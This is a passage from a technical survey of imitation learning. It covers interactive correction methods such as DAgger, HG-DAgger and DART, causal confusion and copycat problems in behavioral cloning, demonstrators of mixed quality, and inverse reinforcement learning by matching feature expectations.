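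$$\min_i \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;=\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

At least one of the learners therefore has a low error in the states it reaches itself. If the expert can undo any one mistake at a cost of at most $u$, the recoverability bound then gives

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

after about $uT$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The execution error grows linearly with the horizon as long as $u$ doesn't grow with it.

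This guarantee assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which deep networks generally don't have. The error $\varepsilon_N$ also covers a wider range of states than the on-expert error does, and it stays large if no available policy fits all of those states. With $u = 30$ and $T = 600$, $uT$ is 18,000 rounds, far more than anyone would run, though in practice a few rounds can be enough.

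### Results in two video games

Ross and colleagues compared plain cloning, SMILe and DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A linear policy chose the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen, and a person provided the steering labels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds, and never fell after 15.

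In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact results of its actions. The learner saw only features of recent screens and its own recent actions. Stages averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Under plain cloning, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings included no examples of clearing an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's learners reached such positions, and the planner labeled them with the action it would take. These learners covered an average of 2,980 units when the learner had full control after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario in early rounds, which kept the dataset from filling with repeats of the same scene.

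The benefit was much smaller for reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where each prediction can use the previous one. Accuracy was 82% when the program ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. Words in this dataset average about eight letters, and most of each input is the image of the current letter, so earlier mistakes can have little effect on later predictions.

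### When the expert is a person

A planning program can label any state instantly, but labeling is harder for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people rely on feedback from the machine they control. If the learner is driving, the person gets no response to their own steering, so their labels may differ from how they would drive if they had control. If control switches randomly between the person and the learner, the steering seems to lag, and people tend to overcorrect. Giving a half-trained policy control of a real car can also be dangerous.

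In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until a person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the actions from these recoveries go into the dataset, so every label comes from someone who was driving at the time.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 meters. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels, then trained for five more rounds, each adding up to 2,000 labels. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner gained control. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the labels. They also tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles, driving roughly a kilometer with each. The plain cloned policy left the road six times and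 had one collision, DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger did neither. The researchers caution that this is too little driving for firm conclusions.

The takeovers can also help identify risky states. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together and measured uncertainty by how much their outputs disagreed. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty in the last quarter of the takeovers. Simulated runs that started in states above this threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per meter as runs that started below it.

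HG-DAgger depends on a person noticing danger in time, so it doesn't suit tasks where failures happen too quickly. Someone also has to watch every run. SafeDAgger, a 2016 method by Zhang and Cho, reduces this work by training a classifier to predict when the learner is about to make an error and handing control to the expert only then. But this brings back the automatic switching that Kelly and colleagues wanted to avoid.

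### Disturbing the expert

The expert can also demonstrate recovery without the learner ever taking control. Suppose a computer adds small random turns to the driver's steering. The car wanders, the driver brings it back, and the recording now contains corrections. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, developed a way to choose the noise. Ideally, it should resemble the errors of the final policy, so that the disturbed expert visits the states this policy will reach. But the final policy doesn't exist until the recordings are finished. DART therefore records some demonstrations, trains a provisional policy $\hat\pi$, and measures how its actions differ from the expert's:

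$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}.$$

For a single action such as steering, this is the mean squared difference. With several actions, the matrix also captures which errors tend to occur together. DART scales $\hat\Sigma$ to match a guess at the final policy's error, uses the result as the covariance of the noise in the next demonstrations, and retrains on all the demonstrations.

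Laskey and colleagues proved that adding noise to the demonstrations reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the learner's runs and the expert's. This result is weaker than it sounds because, without noise, a deterministic expert has zero probability of making the learner's mistakes, so the divergence is infinite, and any Gaussian noise makes it finite. For a loss of at most 1 per step, their bound on the effect of covariate shift over $T$ steps is $T\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the divergence is above 2, the bound is useless because it exceeds $T$, the largest possible total loss.

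The experiments are more convincing. On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did about as well as DAgger. On the hardest, Humanoid, it needed a third of the computing time and lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. In a physical test, four people taught a robot to push objects aside to reach a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more at each of three noise levels. The robot succeeded in 49% of tests with no added noise and 79% with three times the estimated noise variance. Success fell to 72% with six times the variance, possibly because the people found it hard to work against so much noise.

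Zhang and colleagues asked whether the noise has to be adapted to the learner at all. Their theorem covers smooth systems that the expert can stabilize, even if they would be unstable without the expert. Half of the recordings are ordinary, and in the other half random noise of a fixed size $\sigma$ disturbs the expert's actions. The learner's total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is then at most

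$$\text{constant} \times \frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{error on the mixed recordings},$$

where the constant doesn't depend on $T$. Without the disturbed recordings, the deviation can grow exponentially with $T$.

In the earlier one-number system, the bad learner's squared error was at most 0.00000036 on demonstrations that started close to zero. Adding noise between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ to the expert's actions keeps the state moving, so that its typical size is about 0.07. The same mistake now produces an average squared error of about 0.0016, over 4,000 times the earlier maximum, which makes it easy to detect during training.

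Adding noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations is useful because the learner's mistakes also enter the system through its actions. The system amplifies both in the same directions, so the demonstrations contain the most information about the errors that would grow fastest. The noise therefore doesn't have to reach every possible state.

For this result to hold, the recordings must contain the actions the expert intended, without the added noise. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions severely hurt performance at a noise level where training on the intended actions improved it. Some demonstrations must also be recorded without disturbances. In a nonlinear system, random disturbances don't cancel out on average (the average of $x^2$ is positive even if the average of $x$ is zero), so disturbed runs can drift away from the expert's normal path. Zhang and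 colleagues proved that learning only from disturbed runs can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

On HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong fixed noise matched DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, fixed noise helped reliably, while both iterative methods could do worse. This seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that noise of the same size in every direction worked badly. The amount of noise probably explains part of the difference. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for each action, while even Zhang and colleagues' strong setting changes each action by only about 0.4, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. Zhang and colleagues also mixed in undisturbed runs throughout.

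The theorem doesn't apply when a small change in an action has an abrupt effect, such as making a robot's finger miss an object it would have touched. Zhang and colleagues note that random disturbances may also be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

### Getting more from existing recordings

ALVINN's shifted camera views created recovery examples without disturbing the driver. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale used a similar idea in *ChauffeurNet: Learning to Drive by Imitating the Best and Synthesizing the Worst* (2018). For such examples, someone has to decide the right response to each invented state.

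*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) presents PARS, which trains a robot policy to recover from a disturbance without specifying the whole response. The policy predicts 20 actions at a time. Training slightly changes the robot's joint and gripper readings but leaves the rest of the observation alone. The loss on the altered example covers only the last 10 predicted steps, which must match the recorded motion. Suppose a joint moves from 30 to 40 degrees over the 20 steps, and training changes its starting reading to 33. The policy has to rejoin the recorded path by the second half, but the loss doesn't constrain how it gets there. Ordinary noise augmentation keeps the original target for all 20 steps, which mainly teaches the policy to ignore the disturbance.

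Park and Lee tested this on 51 simulated manipulation tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Average success rates for four of the six kinds of policy were:

| Policy | Ordinary cloning | Noise augmentation | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| ACT | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |

These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the PARS figures use the best augmentation setting for each task. With 50 test runs per task, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If Park and Lee chose the settings on the same runs, luck alone could add a few points. They also tested recovery more directly by starting policies from off-course states. With PARS, four of the six kinds of policy predicted motion back toward the demonstrations. The other two, both based on diffusion, still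 predicted motion away from them, but less than without PARS.

PARS must change the robot's joint readings without changing anything else. This is easy when the observation is a list of numbers, but a camera image would also show the arm in its new position. Park and Lee have not yet tested the method with images or on a physical robot.

Another approach changes how much each recorded example counts. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, describe a method called DrilDICE, which they first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. It gives more weight to states where the policy predicts the expert badly:

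$$\min_\pi \max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\text{loss of } \pi \text{ in } s\big] - \alpha\, D(d \,\|\, d_D).$$

Here $d_D$ is the distribution of the recorded data, $d$ is the reweighted distribution, and the last term penalizes large differences between them. The weights must also give a pattern of visits that some policy could produce. For example, they can't emphasize the end of a bend while ignoring its beginning, because a car has to drive through the beginning to reach the end.

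DrilDICE mainly addresses biased recordings, such as those from a camera that records more often in some places than in others. Seo and colleagues tested it on a grid of four rooms after raising one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. DrilDICE averaged 95.0 and plain cloning 88.5, on a scale where the expert scores 100. Over the worst quarter of runs, the averages were 80 and 55. But DrilDICE only reweights the recorded data, so it can't supply the right action for a state that nobody recorded. In Park and Lee's tests, it succeeded only 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for plain cloning of single actions.

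### When corrections don't help

Labels show what the expert would do in a bad situation, but that may not be enough to get out of it. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road beside a cliff. One policy stays on the road for 600 steps but disagrees with the expert on 30 of them. Another disagrees only once, when it drives straight off the cliff, because after that the expert can only go straight too. DAgger's loss is therefore 30 times lower for the second policy. DAgger's guarantee still holds, but $u$, which bounds the harm a single mistake can do, is so large that the guarantee is useless.

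Their remedy, AggreVaTe, takes costs into account. The learner drives until a random moment and tries an action, and the expert finishes the run. The total cost from that moment on becomes the action's label, and the learner trains to choose actions with low costs. The label for driving over the cliff therefore reflects how bad the outcome is. However, someone has to define the cost, and each run produces only one label.

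AggreVaTe can still fail if the learner is much less capable than the expert. Suppose a car can take a narrow road between two cliffs in 10 minutes or a safe road in 15. The expert always gets through the narrow road, so the labels favor it. If no policy the learner can learn keeps the car on that road, the car will eventually fall, even though the learner could have managed the safe road. Letting the learner finish each run itself would show that the narrow road is worse for it, but the car would have to fall during training to show this.

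Corrections don't always save data, even when the learner is capable and mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues showed that corrections have no general advantage over cloning with the logarithmic loss. Their example has only two states, two actions and two possible policies, and a mistake loses at most $u = 1$ point if the expert then takes over. Corrections do help if the learner has separate parameters for each step, because the error bound for a version of DAgger then contains $u$ in place of the largest possible loss per run. If $u = 30$ and a run can lose up to 600 points, the bound is 20 times lower. But almost all practical systems share parameters between steps, and the result doesn't cover learners that can't match the expert.

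Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, however, and a one-minute drive contains 600 labels, many of them nearly redundant. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labeled states instead. It presents STAGGER, an algorithm that asks the expert about individual states, and proves that this takes significantly fewer labels than behavior cloning if the expert can recover easily. In simulated control tasks, interaction also made more efficient use of labeling effort, provided a label didn't take much more effort than one from an ordinary recording. This is a reasonable assumption when the expert is a program, as in on-policy distillation, where a large language model evaluates text that a smaller one writes. A person who has to watch a whole run to label a few moments of it may spend more effort per label than one who just drives.

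## What does the learner copy wrongly even with plenty of data?

A learner can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly and still follow the wrong rule. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal this if the right and wrong rules nearly always give the same action while the expert is in control.

### A brake light that predicts braking

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Two networks learn from the same recordings, one with the whole image visible and the other with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard covered brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only if the light is already on.

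Suppose ten minutes of driving, recorded at ten steps a second, include 20 stretches of braking, and a brake light in each image shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of each stretch and the first step after it. That makes 40 mistakes in 6,000 steps, or 0.7%. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

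De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The previous state and action influence the whole current observation, but only some parts of that observation influence the expert's next action. For the brake light, the important part of the graph is

$$\text{light}_t \leftarrow \text{braking}_{t-1} \leftarrow \text{pedestrian}_{t-1} \rightarrow \text{pedestrian}_t \rightarrow \text{braking}_t .$$

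The light and the driver's current braking go together because the pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there. The causal graph has no arrow from the light to the braking, so if someone switched the light on by hand, the driver wouldn't respond. In causal notation, this intervention is $do(\text{light}=\text{on})$. De Haan and colleagues argue that a robust policy must predict what the expert would do after such interventions, because the learner's own actions also break the usual link between the light and what is on the road.

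"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested whether extra information can hurt by adding the previous action to the observation in five tasks. In three Atari games, a number in the corner of the screen showed the last action. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as those that didn't, or never earned it. In Pong, the extra information reduced both the prediction error and the reward.

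De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The number of collisions varied a lot, but the policy given past positions also drove only about half as far.

Their remedy is to find out which parts of the observation the policy should use:

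1. Split the observation into $n$ separate factors, and let a list $G$ of $n$ ones and zeros mark the factors the policy may use.
2. Train one network on all these possibilities by choosing $G$ at random for each example and hiding the factors marked zero.
3. Run the policy with different choices of $G$ and record the total reward of each run. Alternatively, ask the expert about states where the choices lead to different actions.
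4. Estimate from the results how much each factor helps, and keep the best $G$.

Thirty factors give over a billion possible lists, but step 4 needs only one weight per factor. On the hill-climbing task MountainCar and the simulated robot Hopper, a few dozen runs recovered most of the lost reward. Asking the expert also helped on both, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it didn't work for the Atari games.

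The method depends on separating the factors properly. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the factors in MountainCar, the reward after querying the expert fell from −140 to −165. They also planted the misleading information themselves, so these experiments don't show that the method can find a brake light in a real camera image. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state instead of using rewards or querying the expert. They tested this on only two simple control systems, and they also assume separate factors.

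### Repeating the previous action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied a common form of causal confusion that they call the copycat problem. It can arise when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can infer the previous action from what it sees. A driver at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. Repeating the previous action is therefore correct at all but one step, and a network can infer the previous action by comparing the last two images.

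Wen and colleagues trained policies to imitate an expert in six simulated movement tasks, showing them two successive observations at each step. To measure how much the policies repeated their earlier actions, they trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in every task. On Humanoid, the squared prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the cloned policy. Some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, never started moving.

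Removing the older observation is a poor solution because it can lower the reward. When a single observation didn't include velocities, adding the previous one increased the reward in five of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues instead trained the policy against an adversary, a second network that predicts the previous action from the policy's internal summary of the observations. The policy is trained to make this prediction difficult. The adversary also receives the current action, so the prediction gets no harder if the policy removes information that the two actions share and that it needs to act well. A further penalty limits how much information the summary can carry.

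The full method raised the reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. On the walking task Walker2d, it raised the reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. With only the adversary, the Hopper policy had about ten times the prediction error of ordinary cloning on expert data, yet it earned more than twice the reward. The improvement was not yet significant for policies that act from camera images.

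A learner can also wrongly infer from a car's speed that a stopped car should stay stopped. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate a program that drove in the CARLA simulator. The networks received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always remains so at the next step. During a 30-second wait at a red light, the rule "don't accelerate at zero speed" is wrong at only one of 300 steps. A network that relies on this rule may never restart the car after a stop, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

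They compared networks trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving, all from one town. On streets without other cars or pedestrians, the results were:

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
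| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

More data made little difference in the familiar town and helped slightly in the new one, but it hurt performance badly when both the town and the weather were new. Retraining the same network with a different random seed could change its success rate considerably, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But Codevilla and colleagues also counted cars that stood still for at least eight seconds before a timeout, and found more of them when the network had more training data. They suggest that the extra hours mostly repeated common situations.

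As a partial remedy, they trained the network both to drive and to predict the car's speed from the image. This makes the network more likely to detect visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as open road ahead. The success rate in the new town and weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

### When the expert knows something the learner can't see

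Covering the brake light works because the camera also shows the pedestrian. The problem is harder if the real reason for the expert's action is missing from the observation.

Suppose a prize is behind door A or door B with equal probability and stays there for the whole run. At each step the player chooses a door, and then a lamp turns green 70% of the time if the choice was correct and 30% of the time if it was wrong. The expert knows where the prize is and chooses the correct door 90% of the time. The learner sees only the earlier choices and lamp colors.

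In some recordings, the expert chooses A and the lamp turns red. The probability that the prize is behind A is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79 .$$

The expert's choice is better evidence than the lamp, so A is still likely to be correct. The expert's next choice is A with probability $0.79 \times 0.9 + 0.21 \times 0.1 \approx 0.74$, and a well-trained learner will predict this probability.

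Now the learner plays alone. It has no information at first, so it picks a door at random. Suppose it picks A and the lamp turns red. This choice reveals nothing about the prize, so the correct probability for A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 0.3 .$$

An expert who took over here would choose A with probability 0.34, but the learner chooses A again with probability 0.74 because it treats its own earlier choice as if the expert had made it. If the lamp then turns red again, this further evidence against A makes the learner more likely to choose A. It acts as though A were correct with probability 0.94, although the true probability is 0.16.

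Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Let $h$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the past action and $o$ what the learner saw afterward. The learner weights each possible $h$ by the first of these products, but the second is correct:

$$\text{mistaken: } P(o \mid a, h)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(h) \qquad\qquad \text{correct: } P(o \mid a, h)\,P(h)$$

The correct version omits $P(a \mid h)$ because the learner chose $a$ without knowing $h$, so its choice gives no new evidence about $h$. The learner can still learn about $h$ from the effects of the action.

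More recordings don't help, because 0.74 is the right prediction for the expert's runs. Ortega and colleagues instead let the learner act during training and have the expert say what the expert would do next. If the learner randomly chooses A and sees a red lamp, the expert would say A only 34% of the time, so the learner trains on the right number. DAgger collects the same kind of label to cover unfamiliar states, which is unnecessary if the learner can already predict the expert perfectly. But when the expert has information the learner can't see, the learner needs these labels however well it predicts the recordings.

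Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time. A learner that treated its own choices as evidence settled on the best machine in only one of three sample runs. In another, it played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. When the learner used the correct calculation, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

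### When memory and interaction are enough

Even with the right calculation, the learner can do badly at the start of a run. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, worked out when it can catch up with the expert. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout the run, the learner must eventually be able to identify it from what it has seen, and early mistakes must be recoverable. The door game meets these conditions, because the lamp eventually reveals the prize and a wrong choice has no lasting effect. It wouldn't meet them if the prize moved at random before every choice, or if one wrong door ended the game.

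Under these conditions, a learner with enough memory can match the expert's average performance over a long run if it trains on its own runs. An expert can label those runs, as in DAgger, or the learner can practice until its runs resemble the expert's as a whole, as in some forms of inverse reinforcement learning. If the learner trains only on recordings, the guaranteed limit on its loss includes all its errors from the start of the run, and Swamy and colleagues proved that this loss is unavoidable in some problems.

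Another experiment used a slot-machine problem with five machines and ran for 2,000 steps. Learners that trained on their own runs matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. In some versions, learners that trained only on recordings kept repeating their first choice and were right one time in five, no better than guessing. In other versions they succeeded, and small changes to the expert's error rate or the feedback could determine whether they did. The door example shows why. If the lamp were right 95% of the time, choosing A and seeing red would roughly halve the learner's odds for A instead of nearly quadrupling them, so the learner would usually switch doors.

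Swamy and colleagues found a similar contrast in a version of HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed. The expert knew the target, but the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the learner the last five steps lowered the average reward of behavior cloning but eventually helped DAgger predict the expert's actions in the learner's own runs.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends this theory to hidden facts that change during a run.

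### More demonstrations or more interaction?

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation of the brake-light problem. They point out that nothing important is hidden from the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, so ordinary cloning would learn the right rule with unlimited data covering every situation. In their view, the learner relies on a convenient feature because it has too little data or too limited a policy, and covariate shift then turns small errors into large ones. They also repeated some experiments in which cloning had done badly, including some from de Haan and colleagues, and found that cloning did reasonably well with better optimization and different networks.

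The brake-light example supports both sides. In the 40 steps where the rule fails, the driver brakes with the light off or drives on with it on, so a flexible network could learn the right behavior from them. But these steps remain only 0.7% of the data however long the driver is recorded. Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning can fail even with unlimited data when information is hidden from the learner.

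They divide imitation problems into three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Can the policy class represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the states the learner reaches? | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | More demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Existing demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who labels the learner's states |

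For the middle level, Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to see which states it visits and giving more weight to the expert's actions in those states. If the learner visits a stretch of road five times as often as the expert did, each example from there counts five times. With accurate weights, the execution error grows linearly with the horizon. They couldn't show this advantage on the standard benchmarks, where ordinary cloning already does well.

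Reweighting wouldn't help in the door example. In the recordings, after the expert picks A and the lamp is red, the expert picks A again 74% of the time. Giving all these examples more weight leaves that percentage unchanged. The learner needs new labels or practice with a different objective.

Experiments by Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* suggest that larger datasets don't remove the need to interact with the environment. They trained diffusion policies on simulated manipulation tasks, using camera images as input. Even with five to ten times as many demonstrations, these policies did worse than a method that also practiced in the environment without further human help. The experiments don't show how many of the failures came from causal confusion, and they varied the amount of data rather than the size of the model.

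Large models still have related problems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites findings that general-purpose robot policies can tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and that vision-language-action models respond little to changes in the instruction's wording. It adds that researchers have fixed individual cases but haven't shown that a fix for one works for another. These findings don't show whether large models have fewer such problems than small ones.

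### Demonstrators of mixed quality

So far we have assumed that the expert knows what to do, but real datasets often mix demonstrations from skilled and unskilled people. A policy that imitates them all faithfully will also learn their mistakes.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected 50 demonstrations from each of six people operating simulated robots. Two operators were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). Another experienced operator provided a separate set of 200 demonstrations. The table shows success rates on Square, a task in which the robot must place a square nut on a rod. One policy received only the current state, and the other was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

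| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Better and okay | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the worst demonstrations to the best ones lowered success by 12 percentage points for the policy without memory but raised it by 7 points for the policy with memory. Both policies did better with 200 demonstrations from one experienced person than with 300 from the mixed group. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Mandlekar and colleagues reported each policy's best result during training.

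Memory may help here because the operator's identity is hidden from the policy. A policy that infers whom it is imitating from its own past actions will tend to stick to one person's style. Unlike in the door example, this is harmless, because the nut has to go in the same place whoever the operator is.

Unlike cloning, offline reinforcement learning can use recorded rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. One such method, BCQ, beat cloning on data from partly trained programs, but it succeeded only 14% of the time on Square with data from all six human operators.

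### When an imitator beats its demonstrators

A learner with only demonstrations can sometimes surpass its teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the next character in written records of online chess games, without showing them the board or the rules. Each model learned only from players up to a certain rating. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

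Models trained on several demonstrators' moves outperformed the best demonstrator only when they nearly always chose the move they had assigned the highest probability. If the demonstrators all faced the same positions and contributed equally to the data, a model that instead samples moves at the frequencies it learned has an expected reward equal to the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's.

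Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings but picks randomly among ten moves in endgames, while another does the reverse. If half the positions are openings, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. In every position, the combined data give the best move a probability of 55% and each of the others 5%. A learner that samples from these frequencies finds the best move 55% of the time, but one that always chooses the most common move finds it every time. Choosing the most common move can also correct the random mistakes of a single player, as long as the best move remains the most common.

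The vote doesn't help if the demonstrators share a mistake. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, the most common move is the losing one, and choosing it every time is worse than sampling from the players' moves. The demonstrators' errors therefore need to differ. The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diversity in its data.

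## How is a reward learned from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the expert's reward function from demonstrations instead of copying the expert's actions. The reward can be much simpler than the behavior. For example, a few numbers may describe how a driver weighs speed against the distance to other cars, while the right steering angle depends on many details of the traffic. The learner can also use a simple reward to judge actions in situations the expert never encountered.

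The learner then has to find actions that maximize this reward. If it doesn't know the dynamics, it usually does this by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions in the environment or a simulator and keeping those that lead to high rewards.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the difficulty of writing down a reward for highway driving. People can list what matters, such as collisions and lane choice, but they can't say exactly how to trade these things off. Abbeel and Ng therefore assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features,

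$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state. The designer chooses the features. The weights $w^*$ are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.

The feature expectations of a policy are the totals of each feature that it collects on average over a run:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

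The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less and keeps the totals finite. A policy's expected total reward is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If $\mu_E$ stands for the expert's feature expectations, the learner's reward differs from the expert's by

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|.$$

A learner whose feature expectations are close to the expert's therefore earns almost the same reward, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm looks for such a learner:

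1. Estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any policy and let $\bar\mu$ be its feature expectations.
2. Set the weights to $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, which rewards the features that the expert has more of. Stop if the length of $w$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu$.
4. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest to $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$, and go back to step 2.
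5. After stopping, mix the policies found so that their average feature expectations are as close as possible to $\mu_E$. The mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

Suppose the two features are being in the right lane and being in the middle lane, and $\gamma = 0.75$. A car that always stays in one lane has a discounted total of $1/(1-0.75) = 4$ for that lane's feature. The expert spends the first step in the middle lane and all later steps in the right lane, so $\mu_E = (3, 1)$. The learner can choose among three policies: driving on the shoulder, $(0,0)$; staying in the right lane, $(4,0)$; and staying in the middle lane, $(0,4)$. It starts with the shoulder policy.

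| Round | Weights | Best policy | New $\bar\mu$ | Distance to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 3.16 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | Right lane | (3, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | Middle lane | (2.52, 0.64) | 0.6 |

More rounds would reduce the distance slowly, but the learner can already match the expert by mixing the policies it has. A mixture of three quarters right lane and one quarter middle lane has feature expectations of exactly $(3,1)$. The expert and the mixture both earn 1 if the true weights are $(0.5, -0.5)$, and 1.4 if they are $(0.2, 0.8)$.

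The algorithm did not identify the true weights and did not need to. Under the last weights in the table, $(0,1)$, a car would stay in the middle lane forever, although the expert left it after one step. The mixture matches the expert only on average. One run in four stays in the middle lane throughout, which the expert never does.

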